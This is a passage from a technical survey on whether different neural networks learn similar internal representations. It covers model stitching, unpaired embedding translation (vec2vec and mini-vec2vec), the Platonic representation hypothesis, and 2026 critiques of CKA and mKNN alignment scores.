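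Finally, a count of shared latents needs a null baseline that includes training the dictionary. Ognev and colleagues shuffled their latents a hundred times and got correlations of about zero, but they shuffled them after the dictionary had already learned to make the models agree. *ChronoLens* (2026), which compares languages and historical periods, trains a separate null crosscoder and accepts a result only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many exclusive latents as the null. For shared latents, the equivalent would be training a crosscoder on mismatched passages, as in the stricter null test for separately trained SAEs. The number of latents it labelled as shared would show how many of the 18,940 in the MoE comparison the method could have produced by itself.

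## Translating one model's vectors into another's

A dictionary trained on two models at once can create some of the agreement it finds. Another approach leaves both models unchanged and looks for a map that turns one model's vectors into the other's. What a successful map proves depends on how flexible it is and what information was used to find it.

### Model stitching

Model stitching joins the front of one network to the back of another. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced it for image classifiers, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general tool:

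1. Take two trained networks, A and B, and freeze their weights.
2. Keep A's layers up to some point (the sender) and B's layers after it (the receiver).
3. Insert a new layer between them, usually a linear map.
4. Train only the new layer, so that the combined network does the task as well as possible.
5. Subtract B's own error from the combined network's error. The difference is the stitching penalty.

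A small penalty is meant to show that B can use A's representations. Bansal and colleagues kept the new layer simple so that it would align the two networks without improving on them. The penalty depends on the kind of map as well as its number of parameters. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) found that affine maps (a linear map plus a constant) nearly restored the original accuracy. Maps restricted to a few directions did much worse than maps that only reorder and rescale units, even though the restricted maps had more parameters.

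Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched together language models of different sizes from the same family. They trained affine maps to predict one model's vectors from the other's, then measured the combined model's next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

| Sender and receiver | Receiver's own loss | Loss after stitching | Increase |
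|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m | 3.14 | 3.99 | 27% |
| Pythia-160m to Pythia-70m | 3.60 | 4.21 | 17% |
| GPT2-small to GPT2-medium | 2.77 | 3.08 | 11% |
| GPT2-medium to GPT2-small | 3.07 | 3.35 | 9% |
| Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B | 2.36 | 3.28 | 39% |
| Gemma-2-9B to Gemma-2-2B | 2.52 | 2.73 | 8% |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to the originals, which seems generous. Loss is logarithmic, so the increase of 0.92 for Gemma-2-9B means the probability given to the correct token fell, on geometric average, to about 40% of its former value. All six combinations also did worse than the smaller model of the pair by itself, though only slightly worse for GPT2-small to GPT2-medium.

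Single directions often transferred better. A classifier trained on Pythia-70m's vectors was about as accurate on translated vectors from Pythia-160m as one trained on Pythia-160m's own vectors. Directions that make Gemma reply in a particular language transferred well for some languages and poorly for others.

### What a good fit proves

Suppose someone has 500 texts and a 1,000-dimensional vector for each text in both models. Let X and Y be the tables of vectors, with one row per text. A linear map W translates every text perfectly if XW = Y, which amounts to 500,000 equations in a million unknowns. As long as no row of X is a combination of the others, one solution is

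W = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y

because XW = XXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y = Y. This works for any Y at all. If someone shuffled the rows of Y, so that a recipe in one model was paired with a court ruling in the other, the formula would still give a perfect fit. The fit on those 500 texts is therefore no evidence that the models agree. Only texts left out of the fitting can provide any.

A rotation has much less freedom. It preserves lengths and angles, so it can't fit even two texts exactly unless the angle between their vectors is the same in both models. But it can still overfit, because unrelated vectors in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and a rotation can map any set of perpendicular unit vectors onto any other set of the same size, in any order.

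Rotations work well on new texts when they are fitted to enough pairs of vectors. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) fitted a rotation between each pair of seven text embedding models, using 10,000 documents that both models had encoded. The rotations allowed queries encoded by one model to retrieve documents encoded by another. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), earlier work on image networks trained from different starting weights found that a rotation aligned their later layers as accurately as any linear map.

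### Stitching colours and noise into a digit classifier

Testing a stitch on items left out of its training isn't always enough to show that two networks represent the same things. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network to name the colour of plain patches and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They assigned a digit to each colour and trained a stitch from the colour network into the digit network. On test patches, the combined network was 100% accurate at every layer they tried. The digit network itself scored 99.0% on digits, so by the usual standard the two networks were fully compatible, even though the patches contained no shapes.

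They then replaced the sender with ten random vectors, made thousands of noisy copies of each, and stitched these into the digit network with the same success. With a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy was under 5% at the first two layers they tried, but 97% at the third and 100% at the last three. The classifier's accuracy on real photographs was 76%. In another experiment they stitched a digit network to itself so that it would call every 0 a 1, every 1 a 2 and so on. This worked too, especially in the later layers.

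Smith and colleagues think that stitching succeeded largely because the sender's vectors fell into tight clusters, and accuracy dropped when they spread the noise out. The algebra above explains why clusters are enough. If ten cluster centres are linearly independent, some linear map sends them to any ten places in the receiver, in any of 10! = 3,628,800 orders. A new item lands near its cluster's centre, so the map works for it too. Testing on new items from the same classes therefore can't reveal the problem. A more demanding test would leave out whole classes while training the stitch, then check whether the receiver recognised them.

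The stitch can also do some of the processing. When Smith and colleagues stitched a digit network to itself using the correct labels, its accuracy rose, which shouldn't happen if the stitch only aligns representations. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, had already found that late layers of one network could be stitched into much earlier layers of another. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found cases in which other layers scored as more similar to a given layer than that layer did to itself. Stitches trained on the task produced vectors quite unlike the receiver's usual inputs.

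That paper recommends training the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own vectors, as Chen and colleagues did. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) objects that this can be too strict, because it also penalises differences that don't affect the receiver's later layers. As a compromise, it proposes training the combined network to imitate the receiver's internal processing from the stitch up to the second-to-last layer. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests a simpler check, stitching from a network with random weights. Any success would show how much the stitch had learned by itself.

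### Describing items by their distance from landmarks

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid training a map at all:

1. Choose some items, called anchors, that both models can encode.
2. In each model, compute the cosine similarity between an item's vector and the vector of every anchor.
3. Use the list of similarities in place of the original vector.

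If e(x) is the vector for item x and the anchors are a₁ to a_k, the relative representation is

r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a_k)))

Suppose one model puts "cat" at (1, 0), "car" at (0, 1) and "dog" at (0.8, 0.6). Another model has the same arrangement turned by 90 degrees, with "cat" at (0, 1), "car" at (−1, 0) and "dog" at (−0.6, 0.8). The two vectors for "dog" look unrelated, but if we describe "dog" relative to "cat" and "car" as anchors, it becomes (0.8, 0.6) in both models.

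Moschella and colleagues tried this on FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of English word vectors trained on different data. They tested about 20,000 words, using 300 random words as anchors. Replacing each vector with a list of its similarities to the anchors raised the average cosine between a word's two vectors from 0.01 to 0.86. The first figure is low because the two models have different axes, and the second may be high partly because lists of similarities tend to resemble one another, so the neighbours are more informative. A word's nearest match in the other model was usually the word itself. Its ten nearest neighbours in the two models had a Jaccard score of 0.34 in one direction and 0.39 in the other, which corresponds to five or six shared words.

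### Translation without any pairs

Stitching needs either labels or both models' vectors for every training item, and relative representations need anchors that someone has paired. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried to translate between text embedding models with no pairs at all. Their method, vec2vec, starts from a million vectors from each model, computed from different passages of Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. A neural network learns to translate in both directions through a shared intermediate space. Training combines four requirements:

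- Adversarial: a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it. The same contest takes place in the shared space.
- Reconstruction: a vector sent into the shared space and back to its own model should come back unchanged.
- Cycle consistency: a vector translated into the other model and back should also return to where it started.
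- Preservation of similarities: the similarities between pairs of vectors should be consistent across the translation.

If F translates from A to B and G from B to A, the cycle-consistency loss is

average of ‖G(F(x)) − x‖² + average of ‖F(G(y)) − y‖²

where x runs over A's vectors and y over B's.

A translator can fool the discriminator and still be wrong. For example, if the vectors for texts about football and cookery formed clouds of the same shape, the translator could swap the two topics without being detected. Cycle consistency wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the reverse translator could undo the swap. The similarities between topics can reveal it if football and cookery are related differently to everything else.

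Jha and colleagues tested each translated vector by checking whether the nearest of 8,192 real vectors belonged to the same text. Across 20 combinations of five models, it did for 82–100% of texts, compared with 0.01% for guessing. The average cosine between a translated vector and its target was 0.74 to 0.92, but a poor translation can also have a high cosine. In translating from the Granite model to GTE, vec2vec reached 0.87, while a simpler method reached 0.85 even though it ranked the right vector about 2,680th on average. One reason is that all of a model's vectors share a large component, which Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, puts at roughly 30–70% of their length.

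Six of the 20 combinations are also weak evidence about independently trained models, because they pair GTE, E5 and Stella with one another, and all three are built on BERT. For these six, matching was already at least 99% correct without translating the vectors. Models with unrelated starting weights wouldn't have the same axes, so these three probably inherited theirs from BERT. The other 14 combinations are a better test, and the table gives results only for models with different backbones.

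| Test | Candidates | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| New passages from Natural Questions | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| To or from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions | 8,192 | 0–72% |
| Between GTE and the much larger Qwen | 1,024 | 88–92% |

The translators used for tweets and medical records were still the ones trained on Natural Questions. Untranslated GTE vectors could be matched to the right E5 vector for 98% of the medical records, but translating them with vec2vec reduced this to 54%. Medical records may be harder to tell apart, but that alone doesn't explain the low accuracy after translation. The translator had therefore learned something specific to the kind of text it was trained on.

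Training was also unreliable. For a pair of unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% correct matches in the time allowed. The main results come from the best of several runs.

### Replications

In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) reran vec2vec on Natural Questions. They averaged the results over runs, because you can't tell which run is best without known pairs of matching vectors. They measured the share of candidate vectors that were closer to the translated vector than the correct match was. A perfect translation scores 0 on this measure and a random one scores 0.5. Vec2vec scored 0.41.

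This is a serious problem for anyone using the method, but a much less serious one for the claim that the models agree. Random guessing would match one text in 8,192, so picking the best of fifteen random translators would not produce a match rate of 80%.

Dar's replacement is simpler and more reliable:

1. Shift each model's vectors to have mean zero and scale them to length 1.
2. Sort each model's vectors into 20 clusters, separately.
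3. Pair the clusters so that the similarities among them agree as closely as possible between the models. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thirty times.
4. Use the paired cluster centres as anchors to compute relative representations, and match each vector in A to the average of its 50 nearest vectors in B.
5. Fit a rotation to these provisional pairs, then improve it by repeatedly translating, matching again and refitting.

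Using about 26,000 vectors from each model, Dar got 96–100% correct matches for all 20 combinations in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec had needed one to seven days on a graphics card. One pair of models required 30 clusters, and occasional runs still got only around 90% correct. When Schnaus and colleagues reran Dar's method, it scored 0.0003. Their own method, which also fits a rotation, scored 0.0000.

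These replications strengthen the original result. Vec2vec's translator was a flexible neural network, which might have distorted one space to fit the other. Dar's map is linear and close to a rotation, so it can do little except turn the whole arrangement. The models must already have arranged the texts in nearly the same way, much as McCann found for the internal vectors of Pythia copies.

### How much each method assumes

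| Method | Information about which items match | Freedom of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Stitching trained on a task | Labels for every training item | Any linear or affine map |
| Stitching trained to match vectors | Both models' vectors for every training item | Any linear or affine map |
| Rotation fitted to pairs | Both models' vectors for every training item | Rotations only |
| Relative representations | Paired anchors, such as 300 words | None |
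| vec2vec | None | A neural network, limited by the four requirements |
| mini-vec2vec | None | Close to a rotation |

Agreement between two models is harder to explain away when the translation method learns without paired examples, because it can't memorise pairings it was not given. Twenty clusters can be paired in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. If the two models arranged their texts in unrelated ways, nothing in the vectors would favour the correct pairing, and the method would match new texts no better than guessing. By contrast, stitching colour patches into a digit network succeeds under any pairing of colours with digits, so its success is not evidence that the two arrangements are related.

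The method assumes that the two collections cover similar topics, as both halves of Natural Questions do. It also works best when the models' representations already agree strongly. Across model pairs from seven scientific fields, Schnaus and colleagues found that CKA, the score based on all pairwise similarities, accounted for 69% of the variation in how well unpaired translation worked. With images and captions, they recovered only a rough correspondence.

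Matching texts correctly doesn't show which properties of the texts both models represent. A commenter in *Does the Universal Geometry of Embeddings paper have big implications for interpretability?*, a LessWrong discussion, pointed out that vectors could carry a lot of information unrelated to meaning, such as how often each token occurs, and suggested training embedding models in different languages and translating metaphors between them. Jha and colleagues have some evidence that meaning carries over, since they could sometimes identify diseases from the translated vectors of medical records. For models with different backbones, one of the ten best guesses was right for 9–36% of records, compared with 76–100% when a single model encoded both the records and the disease names.

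A shared tokenizer is an unlikely explanation for the matches, because the models' backbones (T5, BERT and RoBERTa) split text differently. Shared training is much harder to rule out. Embedding models usually learn to give similar vectors to texts that people have paired, such as a question and its answer, and they often learn from the same public collections. Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to networks trained with the same objective and the same kind of data. Two models trained to judge relevance from the same examples could arrange their vectors the same way even if that arrangement reflected the habits of the people who compiled the examples.

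Dar's method takes little compute, so researchers could test some of these explanations directly by running it on embedding models with random weights and on models trained on separate datasets with different objectives.

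## Language and vision models: the Platonic representation hypothesis

Two text models may have similar representations because they were trained on the same text, but this explanation is much weaker if one of the models was trained only on images. Huh and colleagues at MIT used comparisons of this kind to argue for the most ambitious form of universality, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They hypothesise that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", meaning a representation of which events happen and how often they happen together. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Here the models are the prisoners, and the shadows are images, text and other data produced by events in the world. The hypothesis doesn't require Plato's timeless forms.

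### Good models agree, and what they agree on

One of the hypothesis's two claims is that all successful models represent things in roughly the same way. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal and colleagues called this the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. In the opposite "snowflakes" scenario, networks can perform equally well but have incompatible internal representations.

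Bansal and colleagues drew two predictions from the Anna Karenina scenario. Stitching the front of one good network to the back of another should add little error, and the front of a better network should improve a weaker one. Both predictions held for their image classifiers. Stitching a network trained with labels to one trained without them added at most about 5% error, and layers trained on more data improved a weaker network. The colour patches that Smith and colleagues stitched into a digit classifier show that a small increase in error can be misleading evidence of similarity. Bansal and colleagues did at least check that an untrained front stitched badly, especially at later layers.

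The other claim is that the representation good models agree on reflects the statistics of the world. This doesn't follow from the first claim. As Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (January 2026) explains, strong models trained on the same dataset may resemble each other because they have all learned its quirks thoroughly.

### Seventy-eight vision models

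Huh and colleagues first compared vision models with one another. They tested 78 models, which varied in architecture, training method and dataset, on 19 image classification tasks. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best model's score. They grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and measured mKNN within each group, using 1,000 photographs from the Places-365 dataset and k = 10.

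Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations, while weak models' representations varied more.

The training data may account for part of this. Of the 78 models, 49 shared a small architecture and training method but were trained on different image collections, many of them synthetic. The weak models' representations may therefore differ because those models were trained on different synthetic images, while the strong models' representations may be similar because those models were trained on ordinary photographs. Comparing strong and weak models trained on the same photographs would separate the effect of competence from that of the training images.

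### Pictures and their captions

The main experiment compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 of the Wikipedia pictures and their captions:

1. Run each picture through the vision model and its caption through the language model.
2. Average the language model's vectors over the caption's tokens, so that each caption has one vector per layer.
3. For every pairing of a vision layer with a language layer, find each picture's ten nearest pictures and its caption's ten nearest captions, and compute mKNN.
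4. Keep the score of the best pair of layers.

The 11 language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The researchers measured each model's ability by how well it predicted web text. Language models that predicted it better also matched the vision models more closely, and the relationship was roughly linear. Larger and better vision models also matched the language models more closely.

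CLIP scored highest, but it was trained on images paired with captions, so its agreement with language models is unsurprising. That agreement was lower after further training on image classification. DINOv2 and MAE are better evidence of convergence because they were trained on images without captions or labels.

Language models whose representations were more similar to DINOv2's also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. This fits the hypothesis, but it would also happen if larger models were better at everything, including whatever mKNN measures.

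The highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, meaning that on average 1.6 of a picture's ten nearest neighbours were also among its caption's ten nearest neighbours. Unrelated representations would average 10/1,023, or about 0.01, for a single pair of layers. Taking the best pair raises that figure somewhat, because with a 32-layer model and a 24-layer model there are 768 pairs to choose from. Huh and colleagues asked whether 0.16 shows strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain, and left the question open. For comparison, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) later reported scores of about 0.5 on the same collection when both models were vision models or both were language models.

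The result also depended on how the researchers represented a caption. They found no strong agreement when they used the vector of the caption's last token instead of the average of its token vectors.

### Three reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues propose three causes:

- Many tasks. Fewer representations are good enough for a hundred tasks than for ten, so models that have to do more have fewer ways to differ.
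- Capacity. If there is one best representation, two small models may both be unable to express it and settle on different substitutes. Larger models are more likely to find it, even if their architectures differ.
- Simplicity. A large model could fit its data in many complicated ways, but deep networks tend towards simple solutions. The researchers suggest that this tendency grows with size, which would leave large models fewer solutions to choose from.

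All three arguments mainly support the Anna Karenina scenario, in which models that perform well have similar representations. That similarity need not reflect reality, since a hundred tasks that depended on star signs would also narrow the choice of representations. To support the claim about reality, the researchers add that a model fitted to enough data must also fit the process that generated the data. For text, though, that process includes people's writing habits as well as the things they write about.

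Evidence on the causes is mixed. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) broke down the similarities that 162 vision models assign to objects into a small number of dimensions and counted how often each dimension recurred. The recurring dimensions were easier to interpret and more related to what an image showed. But differences in architecture, objective, training data, size and performance did not explain why they emerged. This is some evidence against the capacity explanation in particular, which predicts that size should matter.

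### Why different kinds of data could give the same representation

The theoretical argument starts with an idealised world that consists of a sequence of separate events. Let P(a, b) be the probability that two observations made close together in time are a and b, and let P(a) be the probability of a by itself.

A contrastive learner is a model that learns to tell pairs of observations made close together (positive pairs) from pairs drawn independently (negative pairs). It gives each observation a vector f(a) and uses the inner product f(a)·f(b) as its score for the pair. The argument then has four steps:

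1. If a share q of the pairs are positive, the odds that a given pair is positive are

   q P(a, b) / ((1 − q) P(a) P(b))

2. The learner does best when its score equals the logarithm of these odds:

   f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + log [q / (1 − q)]

The first term is the pointwise mutual information, PMI(a, b). It is positive if a and b occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if less often. The second term, c, is the same for every pair.

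3. Suppose a camera turns every event z into a picture x, a writer turns it into a caption y, and both do so one-to-one, so that different events never produce the same picture or caption. Then two pictures occur together exactly as often as the events they show, and so do two captions:

   P(x_a, x_b) = P(z_a, z_b) = P(y_a, y_b)

4. The PMI is therefore the same for pictures, captions and events, and

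   f_X(x_a)·f_X(x_b) − c_X = PMI(z_a, z_b) = f_Y(y_a)·f_Y(y_b) − c_Y

Two learners that never see each other's data end up with the same table of inner products, apart from a constant. Vectors can't reproduce every possible table, but Huh and colleagues prove that they can reproduce this one if the world is smooth enough. Roughly, this means that events recur often enough near themselves and that the table's entries for pairs of different events don't vary too much.

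### When two events share a caption

Step 3 fails if a caption leaves something out. Suppose there are four equally common events: a red apple, a green apple, a tomato and a lime. Out of every 32 pairs of nearby events, each event is paired with itself 4 times. The red apple and the tomato occur together 2 times in each order, as do the green apple and the lime. Every other ordered combination occurs once. If the events were independent, each ordered combination would occur 2 times, so PMI is log₂(count/2).

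The photographs distinguish all four events, but the captions use "apple" for both apples. In the captions, "tomato" follows "apple" 3 times in 32, compared with 4 expected by chance, which gives log₂(3/4) ≈ −0.42.

| Pair | PMI from photographs | PMI from captions |
|---|---|---|
| Red apple, tomato | 0 | −0.42 |
| Green apple, tomato | −1 | −0.42 |
| Red apple, lime | −1 | −0.42 |
| Green apple, lime | 0 | −0.42 |
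| Tomato, lime | −1 | −1 |
| Tomato, tomato | 1 | 1 |

The vision model represents red apples as more similar to tomatoes and green apples as more similar to limes. The language model has one vector for both kinds of apple, equally similar to tomatoes and limes. Adding a constant can't remove this difference, because the last two rows already match and any shift would make them differ. More data and larger models wouldn't help either, since both models have already found the best solution for what they observe.

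Writing "red apple" and "green apple" would remove the conflict, so more detailed captions should raise the alignment score. Huh and colleagues tested this by having a language model summarise very detailed picture descriptions at several lengths. Longer captions produced higher scores, but this doesn't show that visual detail was the cause, because the language model being tested also had more text to average over. A useful control would be to lengthen the captions with words that add nothing about the picture. *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* (2025) supports the explanation in terms of information, since it found that alignment weakened as each kind of data carried more information that the other lacked.

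The derivation also assumes that pictures and text record the same events equally often. Newspapers report far more plane crashes than uneventful landings, so a model could learn the statistics of newspapers accurately and still be badly wrong about how often planes crash. The proof also doesn't cover most language models, which predict the next token instead of sorting pairs, though Huh and colleagues cite work suggesting that these models learn co-occurrence relations too.

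In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) study another type of model, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA learns to give similar vectors to the two members of a positive pair, while a further condition stops it from giving everything the same vector. They prove that JEPAs trained separately on pictures and text learn the same representation up to a rotation if every observation identifies the state of the world, both models' positive pairs link the same states, and the best solution is unique up to a rotation.

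In *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, Li (2026) objects to the last condition. Balestriero and LeCun describe good positive pairs as two observations of one scene. If both observations always show exactly the same state, training requires only that they get the same vector. Nothing determines which states should be close together, so one model could put red apples beside tomatoes and another could put them beside limes. The objection doesn't apply if positive pairs also link different states that tend to occur together, as they do in the PMI argument and as the theorem's formal definition allows. But Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that a caption describes only part of a photograph, so their theorem has the same gap as the PMI argument.

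### The colour study

Colour is a convenient test because researchers can measure it separately from language. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared language models' vectors for colour words with CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours matches how different they look to people. The distances between the models' vectors resembled those in CIELAB, and the resemblance was closer in larger models.

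Huh and colleagues reproduced this and added a comparison with images:

- For images, they sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels at most four pixels apart from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and calculated the PMI of every pair of colours. Colours with a high PMI counted as similar.
- For language, they put 20 colour words into three simple sentences, such as "This color is" followed by the word, and averaged the resulting vectors. They did this with a contrastive language model and with one that predicts missing words.
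- They then arranged the colours from each source in three dimensions so that the distances fitted the similarities as well as possible, and rotated, flipped and scaled each arrangement to match CIELAB.

All the colour arrangements roughly resembled the perceptual one. The pixel result is the most interesting because nobody labelled the pixels. Neighbouring pixels often belong to the same surface under slightly different light, which would explain why similar colours occur together. Text must produce a similar arrangement for a different reason, and the PMI argument predicts this agreement between pixels and text.

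The study is small, with 20 colour words, and readers have to judge the match by eye. The sources are also not fully independent of human vision, since cameras record red, green and blue to suit human eyes. An animal that sees ultraviolet might arrange the same surfaces differently. The study is therefore better evidence that text and images agree than that these colour categories exist apart from human observers.

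### Limits that the authors accept

Huh and colleagues call their work a position paper and list several objections to their hypothesis. The most basic objection is that some information exists in only one kind of data. Language may be unable to convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest a weaker hypothesis for such cases, that two models agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity.

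"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also discusses likely exceptions to convergence. Robotics has no standard way to represent the state of the world, partly because expensive hardware limits the available data. A system built for one narrow job, such as predicting protein structures, may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with the rest of reality.

The paper's point about researchers matters most for natural concepts. People who build AI often want it to reason and perform like a human, and they favour designs that suit the available chips. Developers might abandon systems that represented the world in an unfamiliar way if those systems did poorly on tests designed by people. The surviving models would then agree partly because people selected them for similar qualities. Adding images to text doesn't rule out this explanation, because the same research community builds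 both kinds of model.

### Supporters and doubters

Phillip Isola, the senior author, told Quanta Magazine that half the community calls the idea obvious and half calls it obviously wrong. He finds convergence more informative than its absence because he thinks science looks for universals. Alexei Efros of Berkeley, who has advised three of the four authors, thinks they are wrong and that differences between models reveal more. He pointed out that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, whereas people visit art museums because reading the catalogue isn't enough. Christopher Wolfram of the University of Chicago warned that a result from one dataset may not hold for a more unusual one.

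Efros's objection is about how far the result extends. If pictures and captions carry the same information, agreement between vision and language models can still be evidence about the things those pictures and captions describe, but it doesn't show how models represent everything else.

Some critics accept the measurements but question the interpretation. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) distinguish a modest reading, on which models converge on similar statistics of whatever produces their data, from a stronger one, on which they recover the structure of reality. They argue that alignment scores can't establish the stronger reading. The MIT authors invite that reading by comparing their idea to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth. *Reality and Practice* also accepts the mathematics, but points out that it only compares relations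 and ends in a co-occurrence statistic. The paper proposes instead that models converge on how people use words and images at a particular time. The PMI derivation doesn't show which of these readings is right, because it takes the events as given and leaves open whether the world or human practice divided them up.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also cites similarities between vision models and brains. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) agrees that we should expect convergence by default, but notes that artificial networks still account for only about half the variance in the activity of high-level visual neurons. That figure has barely changed in ten years, although the models have improved greatly.

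At the other extreme, Trask (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*, infers that AI companies are spending billions of dollars to make copies of nearly the same system. He relies on *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which replaced one language model's internal vector for a country with a rotated and rescaled vector from another model. The model then gave the new country's capital in a median of 41% of cases, compared with 55% when the replacement came from the model itself. This is impressive evidence that language models can use one another's representations. But all 12 models learned from text, so the result supports the Anna Karenina scenario without adding support for the claim about reality. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) is more relevant to that claim, because it compared how internal vectors affect outputs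 in language and vision models and found an approximate rotation between the two.

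## Retests of the Platonic hypothesis in 2026

In 2026, four papers re-examined Huh and colleagues' main evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, which came from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures. The papers reached different conclusions about what vision and language models share, partly because they measured it differently. Huh and colleagues had made two choices that turned out to be important. They used mKNN instead of CKA, and they reported only the best-matching layers for each pair of models.

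### Why wide models get high CKA scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA rises with a model's width, the number of entries in its vectors, even when two models have nothing in common. CKA compares each model's table of similarities between inputs. If the vectors are random and have very many entries, each one is almost perpendicular to all the others, so any two such models have nearly the same table and a high CKA.

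The formula for CKA gives the size of the effect. Suppose X and Y are n × d matrices of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.

- YᵀX has d² entries. Each is a sum of n products that average zero, so its square averages n, and ‖YᵀX‖² comes to about nd².
- XᵀX has d diagonal entries close to n, which contribute about n²d. The squares of its other entries average n and contribute about nd². So ‖XᵀX‖² is about nd(n + d), and so is ‖YᵀY‖².

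Therefore

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d/(n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models would score 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096.

Measured CKA is also too high when the models share some structure. If each column of X has a correlation of ρ with the matching column of Y, the true CKA is ρ², but by the same calculation the measured value is about (nρ² + d)/(n + d). For ρ = 0.5 and a width of 1,024, the true value is 0.25 and the measured value is 0.625. Gröger and colleagues proved that with a fixed number of inputs, the measured value approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever the true value is.

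Real representations vary mostly along a few directions, so their baselines are lower than these. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA after someone has shuffled one model's inputs:

baseline = √(D_A · D_B) / (n − 1), with D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The λs are a model's variances along its principal directions, and D is its effective dimension. Two models with an effective dimension of 50 would have a baseline of only 0.05 on 1,024 inputs, regardless of how many columns they had.

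The baseline for mKNN doesn't depend on width. Each of an item's k neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being a neighbour in an unrelated model, so the average score is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 items.

### Searching for the best layers

Reporting only the best-matching layers adds a second kind of inflation. In the earlier example, comparing every layer of a 32-layer model with every layer of a 24-layer model gives 768 scores. If these were independent chance scores that followed a bell curve, the highest would average about three standard deviations above the mean. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but it still grows with the number of layers.

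Searching for the highest score across layers hardly affects the mKNN result here. Treating the items as independent gives a standard deviation of about 0.001, so the search would raise the baseline from 0.010 to roughly 0.013, well below the highest score that Huh and colleagues reported, 0.16. The search can affect CKA more because CKA's baseline varies by layer, and the highest score can come from layers with a high baseline.

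### Calibrating scores by shuffling the captions

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, T.
2. Assign the captions to the pictures at random, using the same shuffle in every layer, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat step 2 several hundred times.
4. Sort all these scores, including T, and take the 95th percentile as the threshold τ.
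5. Compute the calibrated score, max((T − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a perfect score stays at 1. The search for the best layers has to be part of step 2, because in simulations with unrelated data, calibrating each pair of layers first and then taking the highest result still gave inflated scores.

They applied this to 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs) and measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's ability.

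| Score | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA (unbiased version) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Fit after the best rotation (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, all 204 pairs still scored higher with the right captions than with shuffled ones, on both CKA and mKNN. The agreement therefore remained, but it grew much less with ability, and that growth is what convergence strictly means. The models agreed on which inputs were neighbours but not on the distances to them, since a version of CKA that counts only nearby inputs showed no agreement after calibration.

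Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items they place near each other, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis after Plato's student. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since items would also have the same neighbours in two models that shared the same overall arrangement. Shuffling tests only whether the pairing of captions with pictures matters. Testing whether training produced the agreement requires a comparison with untrained networks.

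### A larger collection of pictures

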